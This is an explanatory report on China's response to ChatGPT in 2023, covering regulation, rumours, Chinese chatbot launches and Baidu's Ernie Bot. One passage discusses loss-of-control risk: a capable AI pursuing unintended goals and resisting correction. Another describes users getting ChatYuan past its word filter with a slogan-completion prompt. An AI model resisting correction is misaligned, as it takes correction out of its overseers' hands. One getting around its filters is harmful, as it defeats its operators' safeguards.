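On 21 February, four lawyers at the firm Han Kun wrote in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) that companies planning something like ChatGPT would have to register users, manage content, label generated material clearly and keep logs, among other duties. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also had to file its algorithms with the authorities and undergo a safety assessment. The lawyers thought this description could fit most internet services. These requirements also applied to foreign companies serving users in China.

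Companies had filed 223 algorithms by January, but only ten (4.48%) generated content; most recommended or searched for it. The lawyers had asked the authorities about the safety assessment and learned that there were no detailed instructions yet and no official channel for passing it. They advised companies to assess themselves or hire someone to do it, and to keep the paperwork.

The law already required safety assessments when the craze began, but whether a service needed one depended largely on its possible influence on the public. A very capable model that a company used only for its own research would probably not have needed one.

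In late February, regulators reportedly ordered Tencent and Ant Group to cut off access to ChatGPT, and wanted companies to report to them before launching similar services of their own, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* (2023). The order is hard to confirm. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* attributes the story to Nikkei Asia and explicitly declines to confirm it, and Gordon (2023) still used "reportedly" in April. The removal of ChatGPT services from WeChat makes some kind of instruction plausible.

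By then, the authorities had a local example of what worried them. On Thursday 16 February, a notice spread on WeChat saying that Hangzhou would end its licence-plate driving restrictions on 1 March. Ma's *Abolition of driving restrictions 'fake news' created by ChatGPT* (2023) reported the next day that a local radio station had traced the notice to ChatGPT. A resident had jokingly asked the chatbot for a news report about the change, documented the process and shared screenshots in a WeChat group. The police had to respond to the rumour and opened an investigation, and the resident apologised.

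The notice was easy to believe. According to Sixth Tone's *A ChatGPT Gag Gone Wrong, a Police Probe, and a Sheepish Apology*, it gave three detailed reasons, and Hangzhou had in fact suspended most of the restrictions in December. One popular comment on Weibo said it was "really scary" that an AI had written the notice. But ChatGPT wrote what the resident asked for, so it had not malfunctioned. The trouble began when people shared a screenshot without the conversation around it, and they could have done the same with a fake notice written by a human.

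Beijing's police also published a warning on WeChat in February. They called ChatGPT fun but told people to beware of "villains" who might use it to commit crimes and spread rumours. They gave no concrete examples of such rumours, as Zhuang noted in *Police in China warn against ChatGPT 'rumours' and scams*. In May, police arrested a ChatGPT user over a fake news story about a train crash, according to Hamilton's *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (2023).

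Some Weibo users worried about the controls themselves. One thought a Chinese version of ChatGPT was impossible because too many words were sensitive. A blogger agreed that AI shouldn't talk nonsense, but wanted it to be able to speak fairly neutrally and objectively.

### Losing control of AI

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security software company 360, said that ChatGPT would probably become self-aware and threaten humanity within two to three years, according to Shi's *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (2023), which cites The Paper. He reasoned that a system with hundreds of billions of parameters would gain abilities its designers could not predict.

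This leaves out most of the argument. A model can have unexpected abilities without being self-aware, and a self-aware model wouldn't necessarily be hostile. Researchers who worry about losing control are usually concerned that a very capable system, whether or not it is self-aware, might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend and then resist being corrected. Over-optimised reward models would have been a better starting point, because they show on a small scale how training can produce the wrong goal.

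Zhou also wanted China to fully support the development of such systems, and hoped it would lead the world in them in two to three years. By his timetable, the technology would become a threat to humanity at about the same time. He had commercial reasons both to promote the technology and to warn about it, since 360 was working on a chatbot and on ways to detect AI-generated attacks.

On 29 March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Zhou now sounded very different from five weeks earlier. The next day, he wrote on Weibo that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and that it was too early to worry about the risks. Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (2023) also reports his view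 that not developing these models would be the biggest security risk. Zhou doesn't seem to have explained the change by saying that OpenAI's models were dangerous and Chinese ones still too weak to be, though that would be a consistent view.

Zhou was talking about long-term risk, which a few scientists in China had been writing about for years. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, of Peking University and later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on machines that could surpass the human brain and improve themselves. Huang was mostly hopeful, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

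In 2021, Huang and six other researchers published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. They named three sources of risk: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". The paper is not very clear about "consciousness", which seems to mean an ability to learn efficiently in some places and a tendency to evade human control in others.

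Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. Zhang was talking about how hard it is to control neural networks, and stressed the dangers of biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, although the remark sounds like Zhou's warning.

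Concern about loss of control came mainly from a few specialists, and a reader who followed the ChatGPT news before the pause letter could easily have missed it. It is hard to say how easy it was to miss, because Chen and colleagues don't count loss of control separately in their category for concerns, and nobody seems to have counted the articles on WeChat.

The letter made the subject more prominent. Huang and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it. A Chinese article that Redian News reposted as *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信* led with Elon Musk's signature and an appeal not to let GPT-4 evolve any further. But its references included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Readers could use these to find the arguments missing from Zhou's remarks.

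### After March

Zeng's research centre, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, asked 566 people in China about the letter in an anonymous online survey that ran until 4 April. In *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), the centre reported that 27% supported the proposed pause and a further 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause would not work. Supporters mentioned loss of control, misuse and unemployment, and some feared that AI would enslave or destroy humanity.

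Respondents agreed much more about regulation, with 91% wanting a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, including 83% of those who opposed the pause. Yet 86% expected large models to be good for society.

The participants were not typical of the Chinese public, since 85% had already used products based on large models. The figures also need some care, because the centre attributes one opinion to 0.15% of participants, which would be less than one person. Still, the survey is good evidence that fears of losing control existed in China too.

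One of the letter's other signatories, surnamed Zhang, disagreed with parts of it but told the South China Morning Post that larger models would put many people out of work. Another, surnamed Cai, thought that AI would outgrow people's imagination in only a couple of years, and that they couldn't just pray for it to be compassionate.

Zeng told Shen (2023) in May that companies were all rushing into large models, but few discussed how to prevent the risks. Zeng thought six months was too short to deal with these risks, but much better than no preparation. Later that month, Zeng and two Tsinghua University researchers, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. They were the only three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).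 The Carnegie Endowment (2025) nevertheless counts the statement among the events that made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though a lower priority than economic growth.

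## The rush to announce a Chinese ChatGPT, and Baidu's Ernie Bot

The rush that Zeng complained about in May began with a leak. According to Pekingnology, Reuters and Bloomberg each reported on 30 January, citing one unnamed source, that Baidu was developing its own ChatGPT. Baidu confirmed it eight days later, and other companies made similar announcements almost daily. Reuters' *Chinese firms working on ChatGPT-style technology* lists many of their statements. Its updated list from April, *Chinese firms working on ChatGPT-style AI technology*, makes it easier to compare what the companies promised with what they released.

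| Who | Date (2023) | What they announced | What outsiders could use by the end of April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 7 February | Ernie Bot, with internal testing to end in March | Ernie Bot, by invitation code from 16 March |
| Alibaba | 8 February | A ChatGPT-style tool in internal testing | Tongyi Qianwen, for selected testers |
| Tencent | 9 February | Research on the technology | Nothing yet |
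| NetEase | 9 February | Teaching tools from its subsidiary Youdao | Nothing yet |
| JD.com | 10 February | ChatJD, for business customers | Nothing yet |
| iFlytek | By 13 February | Related technology in its learning device | No chatbot yet |
| Wang Huiwen's start-up | 13 February | A "Chinese OpenAI" | Nothing yet |
| Fudan University | 20 February | MOSS, a research chatbot | MOSS for a few hours, then its code |
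| Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | 14 March | ChatGLM, in a test version | The test version and a small downloadable model |

Only four of the nine projects had given outsiders anything to use by then, and two of those four came out of universities.

Some of the reported efforts were not firm plans. Chen Liubing (2023), in *Chinese tech giants gravitate toward ChatGPT-like products, services*, repeated a business newspaper's claim that more than ten companies, including Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and iFlytek, had such technology or products. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China*, Tencent had no specific product planned, and iFlytek said it had no ChatGPT-style product in its business. Huawei had a patent but had not said how it would use it. A representative of ByteDance's virtual reality subsidiary said there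 were no explicit plans for a competitor. iFlytek's shares still rose, along with the other concept stocks.

Alibaba made its statement after a newspaper had reported on the project (Horwitz and Goh, 2023, *Alibaba tests ChatGPT-style tool as AI buzz intensifies*). The day before, Baidu's announcement had sent its Hong Kong shares up 15.3% (Reuters, 2023, *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; stocks rally*). A company that kept quiet that week risked looking as if it had fallen behind, and announcing internal tests committed it to very little.

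Some companies had more modest plans for specific uses. JD.com intended ChatJD for retail and finance, and Youdao planned a demo to help students practise speaking and revise their writing. China Telecom was reportedly working on a version for customer service. These goals were probably more realistic than building a general rival to ChatGPT, though they were less newsworthy.

Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the food delivery company Meituan, wanted to build a Chinese company like OpenAI, though he admitted he was no expert in AI, according to *Meituan's Co-founder Aims to Build OpenAI-style Company in China* (Sun, 2023). He put in $50 million for a quarter of the company and reserved the rest for researchers he hoped to hire. TechNode reported his claim that a "top VC" had pledged another $230 million, and noted that he had changed his social media signature from "learning crypto" to "learning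 artificial intelligence".

Meituan agreed to buy the start-up at the end of June. The start-up held about $285 million in net cash, according to TMTPost (2023), and its main asset was a stake in another AI start-up. The cash was close to the total pledged in February, so the start-up had probably spent little, unless investors had since added more.

### What the universities released

The Fudan team in Shanghai named MOSS after a superintelligent computer in the film *The Wandering Earth 2*. Arab News' *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch* (2023) reported that news of the launch drew tens of millions of hits on Weibo and that the MOSS site crashed within hours. In an apology quoted by TechNode, the team called MOSS "still a very immature model" and said that an academic lab could not build anything with ChatGPT's abilities.

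The team behind MOSS, the first university answer to ChatGPT in China, were also open about how they built it. *Fudan University MOSS 16B* says the model has 16 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3, and quotes the team as saying that they trained it on 300 billion English words and only 30 billion Chinese ones. The team tuned it to be helpful, harmless and honest, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

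A shortage of good Chinese text was one of the main complaints in the gloomy Jiemian article that Zhang translated. The reporter, Xiao Fang, cited figures for 2021 that put English at 60.4% of the content on the world's top ten million websites and Chinese at 1.4%, although the two languages had similar numbers of internet users. Xiao blamed Chinese platforms for locking their content away from each other and for rewarding whatever kept people scrolling. Xiao also thought companies were so busy fighting over the same customers that even those that wanted to do research got drawn in.

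The shortage may have mattered less than these figures suggest. Zhang also reproduces a post by Jan Leike of OpenAI, who wrote that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in other languages even though OpenAI had tuned it almost entirely in English. Nobody knew why. If other models behave the same way, a Chinese developer can get much of a model's general ability from English text, which seems to be what Fudan tried. English text wouldn't help much with facts recorded only in Chinese.

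In April, the Fudan team released MOSS as open source. Qiu Xipeng, who led the project, said this might be a "China path", according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023). He suggested that companies could adapt one shared model to shopping, education or medicine instead of each building its own, as many were doing.

ChatGLM got less attention than MOSS. Peng Zhang's *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (2023), a set of slides from the AI company Zhipu, dates the start of testing to 14 March and calls ChatGLM the first available chat model of its kind in China. MOSS and a commercial bot called ChatYuan had both been online briefly in February, so that claim depends on what counts as available. The Tsinghua researchers also published a version with six billion parameters for download, which appears in a timeline by 东昱晓 (2023).

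### ChatYuan's short run

ChatYuan came out on 3 February, before Baidu had confirmed anything. Its developer, a Hangzhou company called Yuan Yu, said it could answer questions on subjects from law to health and help with writing. On 9 February, users found a notice saying that the service had violated existing rules and was suspended, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?*. A later notice referred to "system maintenance" and said the service would return soon. Taiwan News reports that ChatYuan lasted three days, not the six these dates imply, but doesn't date the suspension.

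By then, screenshots of ChatYuan's answers were all over social media. Asked about the economy, it listed weak investment, a property bubble and pressure on jobs, and concluded that the outlook was not optimistic. It called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression. One screenshot showed it praising Xi Jinping as a great leader and a reformist, while another showed it refusing to answer a question about him because the question contained "rule-breaking terms".

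The refusal suggests that Yuan Yu had put a word filter in front of the model. Such a filter blocks questions containing a forbidden name, but a question about the economy contains no forbidden words, so the model answers it from its training. Users also found ways around the filter. When they asked ChatYuan to complete the second half of "Say no to PCR tests, say yes to freedom", a slogan from the protests against the zero-Covid policy, it answered "Yes to virus".

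The notice didn't specify which rule ChatYuan had broken, and the company declined to comment. Many users assumed the answer about the economy was to blame, which is plausible under the content rules of the time but still a guess. One Weibo user joked that a Chinese company with a product as good as ChatGPT would need 5,000 people to check its answers, ten times the size of OpenAI's staff.

### Encouragement from officials

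The authorities wanted Chinese models. On 13 February, the city of Beijing published a white paper that promised to support leading companies in building models comparable to ChatGPT. The city had also opened 15,880 public-sector datasets from 115 organisations for AI companies to train on. Beijing had 1,048 core AI companies, 29% of the national total, and planned to explore a system for governing AI security and ethics, as Yang (2023) reported for China Daily. The datasets probably helped chatbot developers only a little, because a chatbot needs ordinary prose and conversation more than official records.

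The national government was more guarded. At a press conference on 24 February, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that ChatGPT was "very hot indeed" and that China had taken measures on the ethics of AI, but gave no details, according to Stephen Chen in the *South China Morning Post*. Chen Jiachang, a department head at the ministry, went further than most of the explainers had, saying that large language models already had some features of general AI. Chen Jiachang's plans for the technology included wider use in the economy and a system to keep it secure and controllable.

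News outlets emphasized different messages from the event, and a company could read the coverage as either permission to go ahead or a warning. In the Taipei Times (2023), Wang said that technologies like ChatGPT should not be limited too much, although every technology has "two sides". BNN Bloomberg (2023) led with the "safe and controllable" use of AI and long-term monitoring of its ethics. Pekingnology's translation of Wang's remarks includes the part about preventing harm but nothing about limits.

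On 5 March, Wang was clearer about where China stood, comparing building a chatbot to playing football, where everybody dribbles and shoots but few are as good as Messi. Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023) reported the remark eleven days before Baidu launched Ernie Bot.

### The launch of 16 March

Baidu had made a more specific promise than its rivals. On 7 February, it said that Ernie Bot would open to the public in March, and that testing might start sooner "to keep up with Google and Microsoft's pace", according to Global Times' *Baidu plans to launch ChatGPT-styble bot ERNIE in March* (2023). Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, repeated the date to investors on 22 February and said the bot would go into Baidu's search engine first. More than 400 organisations had already signed up as partners, including state media outlets and a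 Shaolin temple.

The launch date seems to have been hard to meet. Semafor cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the bot still had trouble with basic functions in early March, while engineers rushed to fix it. Some employees were selling their Baidu shares before the launch.

Li spoke for about half an hour at Baidu's headquarters, with slides and recorded videos but no live demonstration (Feng and Pan, 2023, *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*). *Baidu's Share Price Tumbles As It Unveils AI-powered Ernie Bot* (Zou, 2023) lists the five abilities the videos covered as literary writing, business writing, mathematics and logic, understanding Chinese, and producing pictures, sound or video as well as text. The bot answered questions about the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, named a company and wrote its slogan, solved a logic puzzle, wrote a poem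 based on a Chinese idiom and made a poster. Li admitted that its English was weaker than its Chinese, partly because it had too little English training data, while the Fudan researchers' bot was weaker in Chinese.

A recording shows that a system gave a certain answer at least once, but not how many attempts that took or how well it answers questions its makers didn't choose. This mattered because Li made large claims. He said that Ernie Bot was close to ChatGPT "or even" GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two days earlier, and that Google and Facebook had no product on the same level. In the same speech, he said that the bot was not perfect and that Baidu was launching it anyway "because the market demands it." *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) quotes both statements.

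Hardly anyone could try Ernie Bot when Baidu unveiled it. The first users needed invitation codes, and companies had to apply through Baidu's cloud service, according to Inquirer's *China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023). A spokesperson had said the day before that journalists could not test the bot yet. Li announced that the number of partner companies had grown to 650, but most of them could not have tried the bot, so their signing up was little evidence of its quality.

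Baidu revealed more about how it had built the bot in its February call with investors than in the videos. Li said on the call that the underlying Ernie model had well over 100 billion parameters, ran on Baidu's own software framework and learned from billions of search requests a day. Ernie is short for "Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration", which hints at Baidu's method of combining text with organised facts. Zou pointed out that Baidu gave no detailed information about the model's parameters at the launch, but a model's size doesn't explain its behaviour. Details about the people who rank the answers, like those OpenAI had published for InstructGPT, are more useful for judging which kinds of answers RLHF has made a model more likely to give.

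Zou mentions one form of human feedback. Baidu wanted its invited users to help improve the bot before a wider release, which could mean anything from bug reports to rankings for a reward model.

### A bad Thursday and a good Friday

About two million people watched on WeChat, and many of them wrote "That's it?" at the end, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shares Rise On Positive Ernie AI Reviews*. One fund manager complained that it was "all just PowerPoints". Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell as much as 10% and closed 6.4% lower, at HK$125.10, cutting the company's value by about $3 billion.

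The next day, the shares rose 13.8% to HK$142.40, almost 7% above their price before the launch, according to Liu (2023) in *Baidu Shares Recover As Users Line Up to Test ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot*. By then, Baidu had said that more than 30,000 businesses applied to test the bot within two hours of the presentation, Toh reported in *Baidu stock rebounds after falling sharply in wake of ChatGPT-style bot demo*. In *Baidu's Hong Kong shares rebound as users test ChatGPT-like Ernie bot*, Baptista and Xue (2023) linked the recovery to the experiences of the few users who had codes.

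Brokers were among the first to test Ernie Bot. Citigroup's analysts found that it was not perfect but could handle most complicated and even absurd questions, according to the South China Morning Post. Bank of America's analysts asked it for advice, analysis, a paper and pictures, and were satisfied, though they warned that their sample was small and might not be representative. These tests are thin evidence of the bot's quality, but they were better than anything investors had on Thursday, when they had seen only answers that Baidu had picked.

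In its own tests, Reuters found that Ernie Bot had a good command of Chinese but avoided some political questions. This avoidance was unsurprising after ChatYuan, and arguably showed that the bot worked as Baidu intended.

As a presentation, Ernie Bot's debut was clearly a flop. Semafor suggests that Baidu may have wanted to avoid public mistakes like those made by Google's and Microsoft's bots, but also that Ernie Bot probably wasn't ready. The two explanations fit together, because a company with a reliable product has less to fear from a live test.

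The case for Baidu rested more on its market than on the bot's quality. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter *Interconnected*, argued that even a lacklustre bot could benefit from being the first from a major company in China. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, found the event disappointing but still recommended the shares, calling Baidu the best "national champion" in a partly closed-off market. Because ChatGPT was unavailable in China, Ernie Bot only had to be better than what people there could easily get, which in March was mostly copycats and university experiments. It was a credible product by that standard, though Li's comparison with GPT-4 had much less support. The investors who bought on Friday were probably right to care more about the weak local competition than about the slides.

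### After the launch

Baidu cancelled a livestream planned for 27 March and met that day with companies testing an industry version of Ernie Bot. Deccan Herald reported that Baidu again used recorded videos, which showed the bot summarising financial statements and producing PowerPoint presentations. State media were already warning of "excessive hype" by 11 April, when Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen and said it would build the model into all its services (Gordon, 2023, *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I*).

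Baidu had promised to open Ernie Bot to the public in March, but did not do so until the end of August. Chinese rules approved in July required AI services to align with "core socialist values", and Baidu needed the government's approval before the launch. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported on 31 August that Baidu had received this approval. Ernie Bot was popular, but it avoided the question of whether Taiwan is part of China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Chatbot Onion Avoids Answering Question "Is Taiwan Part of China?"*. This is odd for a censored chatbot, because the Chinese government has a firm answer to the question. Baidu apparently preferred to have the bot avoid the topic than risk a wrong answer.

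China had at least 79 large language models by May 2023, according to China Daily (2023). *Baidu reveals expectations-beating earnings and touts its new ChatGPT-like AI models* (Lim, 2023) cites an estimate that over 130 were in development by November. Tencent and JD.com had announced models by then. Baidu had released ERNIE 4.0 in October and said its bot outperformed ChatGPT on several Chinese-language tasks. Li warned that American limits on chip sales could force some of these models to merge or disappear, but said Baidu had enough chips in stock for the near term.

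Baidu later lost its lead. In February 2025, it announced that Ernie Bot would become free, amid what Fortune (2025) described as fierce competition. The same week, The Information reported that Baidu was struggling to meet Apple's standards for AI features on Chinese iPhones. A day later, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple was working with Alibaba.
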